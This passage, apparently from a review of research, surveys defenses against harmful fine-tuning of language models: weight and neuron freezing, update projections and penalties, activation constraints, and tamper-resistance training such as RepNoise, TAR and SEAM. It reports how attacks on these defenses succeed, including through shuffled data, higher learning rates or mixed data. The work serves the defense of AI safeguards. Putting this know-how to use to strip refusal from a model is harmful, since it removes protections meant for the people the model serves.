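| 100 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 89% |

After training on ten examples, freezing two thirds of the model cut the attack success rate by more than half. After training on 100 examples, it cut the rate only from 94% to 89%, a difference of five requests that could be due to chance. Freezing less of the model made no difference once the training set had 50 examples.

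The freeze that helped most covered more than twenty times as many weights as the 3% that Wei and colleagues had found to be specific to refusal, so it must have included many weights that serve utility. They gave no utility figures for these runs, so we don't know how much utility was lost for even this limited protection. They argue that the protection was limited because training can make the model comply through other routes that bypass the frozen weights.

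Freezing 67.27% of a model's 7 billion weights still leaves about 2.3 billion that fine-tuning can change. A rank-8 LoRA adapter attached to two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has only about 4.2 million trainable weights, less than 1/500 as many, and adapters of about this size can weaken refusal badly.

Training an adapter is only roughly comparable to fine-tuning a model with some weights frozen. An adapter can change every entry of a matrix, including the safety-critical ones, but it can't change them all independently, whereas a freeze fixes some entries and lets the others change independently. Training a few million well-chosen parameters is enough to undo refusal, but that doesn't show that any few million would be enough. Still, a defender can't assume a freeze will work just because it leaves few parameters to train.

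### Freezing whole neurons

The most favorable results for freezing come from *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026). Li and Kim note that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs. They hypothesize that safety training mainly teaches the model to choose between answering and refusing, and gives it a few stock ways to refuse. Because this choice is simple, it should depend on few of the model's components.

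Li and Kim found those components by scoring whole neurons and channels for safety and for utility, then removing them in groups. They sorted these units in Llama-2-7B-Chat into four types. Safety units, which matter only for refusal, made up 1.3% of the model, and utility units, which matter only for ordinary tasks, made up 13.3%. Another 14.9% were redundant. The remaining 70.6% were complex units, which contribute to both refusal and ordinary tasks, so this study also found heavy overlap between safety and utility.

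Li and Kim then tracked the units through fine-tuning on Dolly, another general instruction dataset. The share of safety units fell from 1.30% to 0.45%, mostly because they turned into complex units. Some complex units, amounting to 1.3% of the model, turned into utility units. They infer that the model learns a new task partly by repurposing units that used to serve refusal, which freezing those units would prevent.

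The smaller of the two freezes tested covered all the safety units plus the complex units most important for safety, about 7.5% of the model. The larger covered every safety unit and every complex unit, about 72% of Llama-2. The figures below are attack success rates on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, judged by whether the reply contained typical refusal phrases.

| Model and training data | Before training | No freeze | Small freeze | Large freeze |
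|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 0.2% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 1.5% | 14.2% | 11.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 1.5% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 15.2% | 89.6% | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 15.2% | 97.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |

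On Llama-2, the small freeze prevented between 46% and 71% of the rise in attack success. On Llama-3 and Mistral, it prevented between about 16% and 30%. For Llama-3, Li and Kim also froze the first 12 blocks of layers to save computing power. They argue that no one should expect a freeze to keep a poorly aligned model safe, and Mistral did answer many harmful requests before any fine-tuning. But poor initial alignment doesn't explain the smaller effect on Llama-3, which started with an attack success rate of only 1.5%.

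The frozen models scored about as well as the ordinary ones on utility benchmarks. After Alpaca training, Llama-2 averaged 60.7% across ten benchmarks both with and without the freeze. After Dolly training, Llama-3 averaged 69.7% with the freeze and 69.2% without it. A frozen model might seem safe only because it had learned less, so Li and Kim doubled the frozen models' passes over the data, which brought their training loss down to that of the ordinary models or lower. This control makes the result more convincing, but it requires twice as much training. The benchmarks mostly measure abilities the models already had, however, so they are weaker evidence about whether a frozen model could learn a difficult new skill.

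The choice of which units to freeze matters as well as their number. With 28.1% of the weights frozen in both cases, Llama-2's attack success rate after Alpaca training was 3.9% when the frozen weights were the consecutive layers that the SafeLayer method recommends, and 2.3% when they were the units that Li and Kim selected. Training fewer parameters, as LoRA does, did not protect refusal by itself. When Li and Kim tested the 330 prohibited requests from the 2023 experiments, the share of replies with the worst harm grade was 16.1% after full fine-tuning on Alpaca, 25.2% after LoRA and 4.5% with the large freeze.

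### Strengthening safety neurons in advance

Freezing safety weights requires the cooperation of whoever fine-tunes the model. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, RSN-Tune, that is meant to work without that cooperation. RSN-Tune first identifies safety neurons, which consistently matter when the model handles harmful requests, and "foundation neurons", which matter for ordinary text from Wikipedia. It then trains the model on refusals, changing only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. If someone later fine-tunes the whole model in the usual way, and the new task mostly changes foundation neurons, the strengthened safety neurons should survive.

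Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two models on GSM8K. The share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered rose from 0% to 41% without RSN-Tune and to 26% with it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 36% to 79% without RSN-Tune and to 41% with it. Accuracy in mathematics was almost the same in both conditions. Llama-2 reached 26.5% without RSN-Tune and 26.2% with it, and Mistral reached 63.4% and 63.2%.

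RSN-Tune's protection came mostly from excluding the safety neurons that are also foundation neurons. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened all the safety neurons, including the shared ones, the harmful shares after GSM8K training were 38% for Llama-2 and 72% for Mistral, barely better than with no preparation. They say RSN-Tune can't bring the harmful share down to zero because too few safety neurons lie outside the foundation neurons. Here the overlap limits the protection directly, since the method can strengthen only the neurons that safety and utility don't share.

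Li and Kim later froze the neurons that this search selects and found little benefit. Freezing 0.4% of Llama-2 lowered the attack success rate after Alpaca training from 5.3% to 5.2%, and freezing 6.3% lowered it to 4.4%. They argue that the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks refusal is too small to preserve refusal when frozen. This is consistent with the distinction between weights that are necessary for refusal and weights that are sufficient for it. However, Zhao and colleagues did not use the neurons this way, so the comparison does not test their method.

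### Which part of an update is dangerous?

To use a projection or penalty method, a defender must choose which directions of change to suppress. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the alignment update can be used to identify these directions. They fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then used the I − P rule to remove the part of each update along the strongest alignment directions.

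Deleting more of the alignment directions reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced accuracy on GSM8K. When randomly chosen directions were deleted as a control, harmfulness fell at a similar rate and accuracy fell more slowly, so a defender would have done better to delete directions at random.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, took the opposite view of the same directions. They report that a model stays safe when its weights move a long way along the alignment direction, but loses refusal quickly when they move in harmful directions. They call the region in which the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin". Their method therefore penalizes the part of an update that lies outside the alignment direction:

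L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss and C projects onto the alignment direction. If the update is (3, 4) and the alignment direction lies along the first axis, Ponkshe and colleagues would delete the 3, while AsFT would penalize the 4.

Yang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained rank-8 adapters on 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful and the rest mostly news articles to sort by topic. A separate model then judged the replies to new malicious instructions, and the harmful score is the share it judged unsafe. One baseline was Safe LoRA, the projection method.

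| Method | Harmful score, clean data | Harmful score, 20% harmful data | Accuracy, 20% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.4% | 46.8% | 83.8% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| AsFT | 1.6% | 6.0% | 82.8% |

AsFT prevented most of the damage and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. It also lowered the harmful score on three tasks besides news articles, including GSM8K, and on models from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2 families. It protected less well against some harmful data. When 10% of the examples came from BeaverTails, which Ponkshe and colleagues also used, the harmful score was 37.2% with ordinary training and 14.4% with AsFT, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.9%.

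Timing probably explains part of why one team found that safety and utility fall together while the other found that a defender can keep nearly all the utility. A penalty applies throughout training, so the optimizer can search for a solution that both learns the task and satisfies the constraint. A projection removes part of a finished solution, and no further training repairs the damage. Safe LoRA's results support this explanation, because it favors the same directions as AsFT but acts after training, and it did worse on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that its projection disrupts features the adapter has learned across several layers.

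The theory behind AsFT is less secure than its results, though the penalty can be useful to a defender even if the geometric explanation for it is wrong. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates are nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. But squaring those figures shows that more than 99.99% of either kind of update lies outside the alignment direction. If C covers only that one direction, AsFT penalizes almost all of nearly any update, and it may work mainly by limiting how far the weights move. The earlier finding from Ponkshe and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the claim that movement along alignment directions is safe, because harmful updates kept more of their effect when the researchers retained the strongest alignment directions than when they retained random ones.

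### Constraining the representation of refusal

*RefusalGuard*, a paper from May 2026, moves the constraint from the weights to the activations. The method leaves every original weight frozen and trains small modules that edit the model's internal state h as it processes a text. Each module adds a correction, so the edited state is h̃ = h + Δ(h). Before training, the defender finds a low-dimensional subspace of activations that carries refusal in the aligned model. The loss then becomes

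L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

where P projects onto the refusal subspace. The modules can edit the state freely in other directions, but the loss rises when they interfere with refusal.

Because the weights never change, the directions that control refusal are more likely to keep controlling it than under ordinary fine-tuning, although edits in one layer can still affect later layers.

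The main test used only ten harmful training examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier methods that reshape a model's internal representations of harmful content.

| Method | Attack success rate on AdvBench | Replies with the top harm grades | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 67% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 23.0% | 34% | 73.0% |
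| RepBend | 12.0% | 28% | 70.5% |
| *RefusalGuard* | 0.85% | 21% | 67.0% |

The attack success rate was the lowest in any of these experiments. The penalty itself seems largely responsible, because the same kind of module trained without it lost refusal quickly. But utility fell more than with the other favorable methods. Accuracy was nine percentage points below LoRA's on GSM8K and six to seven points below on two other benchmarks. Across the four methods, every gain in safety came with a loss in mathematics performance.

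The harm grades also make "near zero" look too generous a description of *RefusalGuard*'s results. For LoRA, the attack success rate roughly matches the share of replies with the highest or nearly highest harm grades. For *RefusalGuard*, that share is about 25 times the attack success rate. Its average grade of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about what a model would get if a fifth of its replies received a 5 and the rest a 1. Either the grader was too severe or the attack success rate missed a good deal of harm, though *RefusalGuard* still does best on both measures.

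### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different results for the unprotected model, even though most of them use Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wei and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 94% after training on 100 Alpaca examples with no freeze, while Li and Kim measured 5.3% after training on all 52,000. Both teams used requests from AdvBench and looked for refusal phrases in the replies. Results for GSM8K differ similarly, with Zhao and colleagues measuring 41% without protection and Li and Kim measuring 5.4%.

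Li and Kim present their freeze as more robust than the one Wei and colleagues tried, partly because it survived training on all of Alpaca, while the earlier one failed after 50 examples. But their freeze had to prevent a rise of only about five percentage points, compared with more than ninety for the earlier one. The larger dataset did not cause more damage, so training settings such as the learning rate probably account for much of this difference. A fair comparison would require running both freezes under the same settings.

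In Li and Kim's experiments with models other than Llama-2, even the large freeze left the attack success rate above 40% where unprotected training had raised it above 60%, as it did for Llama-3 on Dolly and for Mistral on both datasets. These results look much more like Wei and colleagues' than the Llama-2 results do. Freezing whole neurons may well be better than freezing scattered weights, but in these experiments it came close to preserving refusal only where unprotected fine-tuning did little harm.

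The measured size of the benefit can also depend on the metric. For Mistral after GSM8K training, Li and Kim found that the small freeze lowered the attack success rate by 25 percentage points, from 97.3% to 72.3%, when they searched replies for refusal phrases. The rate fell by less than six points, from 95.4% to 89.8%, when they used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, to judge replies to the same requests. The two measures can disagree because a reply can contain a refusal phrase and still provide what the user asked for, or omit the phrase and provide nothing harmful.

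Wei and colleagues, Li and Kim, and Zhao and colleagues trained on harmless examples, so their results concern accidental loss of refusal. Yang and colleagues and *RefusalGuard* included harmful examples, so their tests are relevant to a hostile customer who uploads a dataset to a provider's service. Their harmful datasets were small, though, with ten examples in one case and at most a few hundred in the other. Thousands of examples would push harder against the penalty, which discourages change but doesn't prevent it, so success against a small dataset is limited evidence about a large one.

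In every experiment except those on RSN-Tune, the researchers applied a constraint during training or to the finished update, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights can skip it. RSN-Tune needs no constraint on later training, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only with training on harmless mathematics. The favorable results are therefore useful to a provider that controls the training program or a company that wants its chatbot to stay safe, but they give no reason to expect protection once the weights are public.

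An attacker's control over the training can't explain the failure that Wei and colleagues observed. The safety weights stayed frozen at every step, the data was harmless, and nobody was trying to remove refusal, but the model still lost it.

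## Why does overlap create a dilemma for the defender?

The freeze that Wei and colleagues tried probably failed because refusal also depended on weights they had left free, and freezing those too could have made the model harder to teach. In general form, the argument runs:

1. To protect refusal in the weights, a defender has to choose a set S of weights or directions of change and restrict how training can alter it.
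2. S is either largely separate from what serves utility, or it overlaps with it.
3. If S is separate, restricting it costs little utility. But anyone who holds the weights can then find S and disable it, also at little cost to utility.
4. If S overlaps with utility, restricting all of it blocks some of the changes that a legitimate new task needs.
5. If the defender leaves the shared part free to avoid that cost, training can weaken refusal through it.
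6. So no choice of S gives protection that is both cheap for legitimate users and durable against people who hold the weights.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "separate", "cheap" and "durable" are all matters of degree, so the severity of the dilemma depends on how much learning is blocked and how easily refusal can be removed. The two problems also involve different people, since blocked learning hurts legitimate users while the danger of easy removal comes from attackers.

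### If safety is separate

At least part of refusal seems to be easy to separate from utility. Removing less than 3% of the weights was enough to end refusal in Llama-2, and adding refusal can also leave utility largely intact. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small adapters only on 4,000 manipulative harmful prompts paired with safe answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on one set of such prompts fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Training all the weights on the same data ended nearly all harmful answers but cut the MMLU score to 9.3. The adapter reduced a Mistral model's MMLU score more, by about 6%.

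Mou and colleagues call the adapter a "plug-and-play" safety patch. A separate patch is convenient for the developer to add, but a recipient can just as easily leave it out. They say the adapter reduces utility only slightly because its directions are largely perpendicular to the main directions of the model's existing weights. That doesn't guarantee that the patch will survive later training, because a new task may require changes in directions that the existing weights barely use.

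Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, also train a model for safety while steering the updates away from its general abilities. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, summarizes their results as a loss of less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. The overlap therefore looks partial, and it affects some abilities more than others.

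### What overlap costs in the simplest case

Suppose a defender protects a single direction v, a vector of length one, and a user's training produces a useful update u. Let φ be the angle between them (θ already stands for the weights). Deleting the protected direction from the update leaves

u′ = u − (u · v)v

The deleted piece has length ‖u‖ |cos φ|. Since it is perpendicular to what remains, Pythagoras' theorem gives

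‖u′‖² = ‖u‖²(1 − cos²φ)

At a cosine of 0.1, the update keeps 99% of its squared length and protection sacrifices almost no utility, but at 0.8 the update keeps only 36%.

For one small training step, the deletion reduces the update's usefulness in the same proportion as its squared length, though the two are different quantities. If u = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the task loss, the step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². The deletion cuts this to about η‖g‖²(1 − cos²φ), which is 36% of the original reduction at a cosine of 0.8. The user can recover some of the difference by taking a longer step in the remaining direction. A step as long as the original would achieve sin φ, or 60%, of the original reduction.

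Young derives a more general version for changes in a model's internal representations. The "tax rate" is τ = ‖P_C v‖², where v is the safety direction and P_C projects onto the directions that serve the model's abilities. If B is the largest change allowed, safety can improve by at most B√(1 − τ) without affecting any ability. For a single ability, τ = cos²φ.

The same geometry allows for partial protection. Let ΔS be the change in safety and ΔC the change in the ability. Young's trade-off curve, rearranged to give the best ΔC for a chosen ΔS, is

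ΔC = ΔS cos φ + sin φ √(B² − ΔS²)

Suppose B = 1 and the cosine is −0.8, so learning the task damages refusal. Unrestricted training gains 1 unit of ability and loses 0.8 units of safety. Training that fully protects refusal gains 0.6 units of ability and loses no safety. Accepting half the damage, a loss of 0.4 units of safety, allows a gain of 0.87 units of ability. A defender who can tolerate some loss of refusal therefore faces a less stark choice between blocking learning and exposing refusal than the premises suggest.

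The amount of a useful update that is lost also depends on how many directions the defender protects. If the update spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, deleting eight of them removes 0.2% of its squared length, and deleting half of them removes 50%. A small S would therefore remove little of the update even with some overlap, but the freezing experiments suggest that a small S often protects too little.

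### What the toy model leaves out

Squaring the cosine hides its sign. At a cosine of +0.8, the useful update also strengthens refusal, a benefit Young calls a negative tax, and deleting the shared part would lose it. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) delete only the part of each training gradient that conflicts with safety. They find that safety gradients occupy few directions while utility gradients spread over many, and that the two often conflict. Their method kept task performance and recovered nearly all of the original refusal, even when the training was adversarial.

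The toy model also treats all directions as equally sensitive. *The Geometry of Forgetting* instead estimates the loss of alignment from an update δ as ½δᵀFδ. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the model's answers to safety-related prompts change as the weights move. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A change of length 0.1 then causes an estimated loss of 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second. A defender who knows F can concentrate on the few directions where movement causes the most loss.

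Those directions may not stay put during training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider an update that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and should therefore be harmless. As the weights move, the gradient changes and the path bends. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. The term in t avoids the sensitive directions, but the term in t² may not. If it doesn't, the drift into them grows as t². The damage grows with the square of the drift, and hence as t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by sixteen.

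Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but their proof covers only early training and assumes that the curvature pushes toward the sensitive directions. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions, but computing the curvature term required too much computation. Projecting the sensitive directions out of every step would stop the drift completely, despite the curvature, if those directions were fixed. However, they rotate as the weights change, so the defender has to keep finding them again. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of adding safety without harming general abilities, and periodically recomputes the directions to avoid.

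Finally, the toy model assumes a fixed useful update, whereas real training may reach the same result through a different one. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the aligned ones. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the aligned weights barely changed (0.90 to 0.88). By comparison, learning a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2. In a separate test, they confined harmful training to a few randomly chosen directions, and it still restored harmful answers in every trial.

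This redundancy makes it risky to leave any part of the model free, as premise 5 requires. But it presumably also helps legitimate users, since a model that can't learn a task through one direction may learn it through others. This fits the small loss of utility under AsFT.

### Could overlap protect refusal?

Wei and colleagues suggested that developers might build safer models by making the safety-critical regions hard to isolate. If removing refusal also ruined the model, an attacker would gain little. Their experiments give this some support, because utility collapsed when they removed the top safety weights without first excluding those that also matter for utility. SEAM, a defense that deliberately couples safety to utility, applies a similar idea to fine-tuning.

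However, setting weights to zero is a crude way to change a model. Fine-tuning gives them new values, and an attacker who controls the training can use both useful and harmful data, so that utility recovers while refusal does not. This is possible even when utility and refusal share weights, because a pretrained model that hasn't yet had safety training already has much of its utility and little refusal in the same matrices.

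Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that a successful attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. They tested six defenses, some designed to make capability collapse under harmful training, on four open-weight models. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In some runs harmfulness rose only as capability fell, so overlap may well make an attack more expensive. But the training data was entirely harmful, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the lost capability some useful data would have preserved. Overlap may add the cost of that data and the extra training, which helps the defender somewhat, but the attack remains feasible.

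### Could a curved boundary separate them?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested only for flat subspaces, so a curved surface might still give the model plenty of room to learn without losing refusal.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and refuses reliably whenever they lie on the circle x² + y² = 1. At the point (1, 0), y can change freely according to a linear analysis. Moving in a straight line to (1, 0.1) puts the model only 0.005 outside the circle, but continuing to (1, 1) puts it 0.41 outside. A defender who follows the circle instead can raise y to 1 while lowering x to 0, and the model will still refuse reliably.

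A defender can try to stay near such a surface without mapping it, by constraining what the model does instead of where its weights are. Lu and colleagues do this with what they call safety anchors. Before fine-tuning, the provider feeds the aligned model a few harmful requests x and records its final internal state h₀(x), from which it computes the next piece of text. The training loss then becomes

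L = L_task + λ · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The weights can change in any way that keeps these final states close to their recorded values. The weight settings that match those values exactly generally form a curved surface.

Lu and colleagues tested eight anchors on Llama-3.1-8B, with training data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over four tasks, the model gave harmful replies to 5.7% of harmful requests, compared with 70.7% after ordinary training and 52.5% with Lisa, which penalizes distance in the weights. Average task performance was 78.2%, compared with 78.1% after ordinary training. The anchors and the test requests were different items from the same public collection, so it is less clear how well the method would handle unfamiliar kinds of harm.

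This is good evidence against the claim that protecting refusal must block learning. But it helps only a defender who controls the training. A clean separation of any shape would also mean that a model can lose refusal and keep its utility, which is what an attacker wants.

### Is entanglement the real limit?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, however separate safety and utility are, so overlap might have little to do with why protection fails. We can test this by imagining a different amount of overlap with the same person controlling the training.

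An attacker who runs the training doesn't have to respect S, however much safety and utility overlap. The overlap only changes how difficult the attack is. The objection is correct for downloaded weights, where the effective limit on an attack is access to the weights.

If the provider runs the training, removing the overlap meaningfully reduces how much utility customers lose when the provider freezes safety weights. The overlap therefore limits what weight-level protection can achieve in this case, although the results with safety anchors suggest that other methods can avoid much of that limit.

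### Where the argument applies

Separation would have no downside for the company with the school chatbot, since nobody there is trying to remove refusal. Overlap forces the company to manage a tradeoff between safety and utility, and the size of that tradeoff depends on the task. Young proposes estimating it before training, from the squared cosine between the safety direction and the direction that serves each ability. Springer and colleagues tested a related forecast on two small models, scoring each weight change by its size and how sensitive refusal was to it. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly distinguished the datasets that damaged refusal from the harmless ones. The relationship was unclear with LoRA, which a small company is more likely to use, so the company would still have to test refusal after training.

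A provider that fine-tunes models for customers doesn't hand over the weights, so it has no reason to fear separation either. Overlap is a more serious problem for the provider than for the school, because a customer may supply malicious data. But besides freezing a fixed set of weights, the provider can anchor the model's responses, remove conflicting gradients at each step, or repair refusal after fine-tuning. Repair may also take less compute than repeating the full safety training. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single general refusal example closely approximates the gradient from a whole batch of safety examples. Overlap is therefore an argument against a fixed freeze, but it doesn't show that the provider has to choose between safety and a useful service.

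The developer of an open-weight model faces the full dilemma, because schools and attackers receive the same file. If refusal is separate from utility, a school can easily preserve it, but an attacker can also easily remove it. If the two are entangled, the attacker may have to work harder, but the school is also more likely to damage refusal by accident or to lose performance while protecting it.

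## Can a whole model be trained to resist harmful fine-tuning?

The developer of an open-weight model can also try to train the whole model before release so that harmful fine-tuning works poorly on it, whichever weights the attacker changes. This approach doesn't require locating the safety-critical weights.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out what such a defense should achieve. Let θₜ stand for the model's weights after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, h for a harmfulness score, and φ for the highest score the developer will tolerate. The developer wants released weights θ that maximize

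min { t : h(θₜ) > φ }

which is the smallest number of steps that makes the model unacceptably harmful. The model should also keep its utility, remain trainable on harmless tasks, and resist harmful examples that the developer never saw. By this definition, a defense succeeds if the attacker would need more steps than they can afford.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only stops the model from using it. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove that knowledge by minimizing a loss with three parts:

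L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and minimizing it preserves utility. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and because of its minus sign, training makes those answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the distribution of each layer's activations is from random noise when the model processes harmful text. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text that later layers could use to produce a harmful answer.

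The tests used Llama-2-7B-chat and a classifier that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at the highest learning rate tested, raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.73. With RepNoise, the score reached 0.12, but with the noise term removed from RepNoise, it reached 0.77. Extra training on refusals did no better than no defense.

RepNoise also had to change the early layers to protect the model. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first third of the layers while applying it, a weaker attack raised harmfulness to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when they trained every layer.

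RepNoise reduced the model's utility very little. The model's score fell by no more than two percentage points on any of seven benchmarks, and it learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original model did.

A control model that started from random weights, and so had no prior knowledge, scored 0.82 for harmfulness after the same harmful training. The classifier evidently reacts to text that sounds harmful, whether or not it would help anyone. A low score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model resisted the training, but a high score doesn't show that the attacker has obtained a capable model.

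Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can still defeat RepNoise. It resisted fine-tuning on categories of harm missing from the defense data, as long as the examples came from the same collection as that data, but fine-tuning on harmful questions from a different collection could break it. That is a serious weakness, since a developer can't know what data an attacker will use.

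### Training against simulated attacks

A more direct approach is to attack the model repeatedly during its own training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and run a simulated attack on the copy, which is 64 steps of fine-tuning in the main experiments.
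2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become, using a tamper-resistance loss L_TR.
3. Estimate how to change the original weights so that the attacked copy would have been safer.
4. Update the original weights in that direction, with a second loss that preserves utility, and discard the copy.

The whole procedure minimizes

λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

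L_retain combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and utility.

Computing the exact gradient in step 3 would require tracing how a small change in θ affects every step of the simulated attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement δ. It computes the gradient of L_TR at θ + δ and uses that gradient to update θ.

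The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping the attacker's loss high, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding high entropy (very uncertain predictions) instead led the model to disrupt the simulated attack throughout.

They used the entropy version for hazardous knowledge, first suppressing the knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then applying TAR to keep fine-tuning from restoring it. They measured the knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. Its questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons development and cyberattacks without asking for anything directly hazardous. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the results after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning runs, typically of 500 steps.

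| Domain | WMDP, no defense | WMDP with TAR, before attack | WMDP with TAR, after attack | Unrelated MMLU subjects: no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Other methods of suppressing knowledge did much worse. With the best of them, biosecurity accuracy returned to 61.3% after the same attacks. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

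For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the entropy loss with one that rewards the attacked copy for preferring refusals to harmful answers. The gain was far smaller than for hazardous knowledge. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The model's score for conversation quality on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. In their 2024 evaluation of open-weight safeguards, Qi and colleagues left out the refusal version partly because its reported benefit was marginal. There is therefore little support for extending the claim that TAR makes models strongly tamper-resistant from hazardous knowledge to refusal.

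### Making harmful training destroy the model

SEAM takes the overlap that frustrates other defenses and tries to use it against the attacker. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that learning to give harmful answers damages its general ability. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary data. One step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by −ηg_a, which changes the loss on ordinary data by approximately

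−η(g_a · g_b) = −η‖g_a‖‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b)

If the cosine is 0, a small harmful step does not affect ordinary ability. If it is −1, the step raises the ordinary loss as much as any step of that length can. SEAM therefore includes the cosine in its training loss and pushes it toward −1.

The method has two more terms. One makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse, which also proved necessary for preserving its utility. Minimizing a cosine between gradients would normally require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

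The defense lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the defended model scored 17.3% and the undefended one 18.8%. The defended model did slightly better on one instruction-following test. Harmfulness stayed low under weak attacks. The strongest attacks reduced the benchmark average to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

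Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised only if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its benchmark average stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions. But the model narrowly failed by the same standard in another test, where the attacks used categories of harm that SEAM's training had left out. The weakest of these attacks produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left the benchmark average at 49.7%. That harmfulness score is still much lower than the undefended model's 27.1%, but it shows that an attack too weak to trigger the collapse can still have some effect.

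An attacker could also try to protect the model's general ability by mixing harmful data with useful data. In a test where 20% of the data was harmful, harmfulness was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it. The benchmark average hardly changed, so this protection came from resistance rather than self-destruction. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks adapted to their defense, but left for future work stronger attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. All of their results concern refusal, so they don't show whether SEAM could protect against the recovery of hazardous knowledge.

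### Repeating the attacks

Qi and colleagues downloaded the published RepNoise model and repeated the original attack with the same code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the order of the training examples. The original program had kept the order fixed, so the published scores were reproducible but didn't show how widely results varied with the order. Over five shuffled runs at each of the two higher learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training library, the attack succeeded more consistently.

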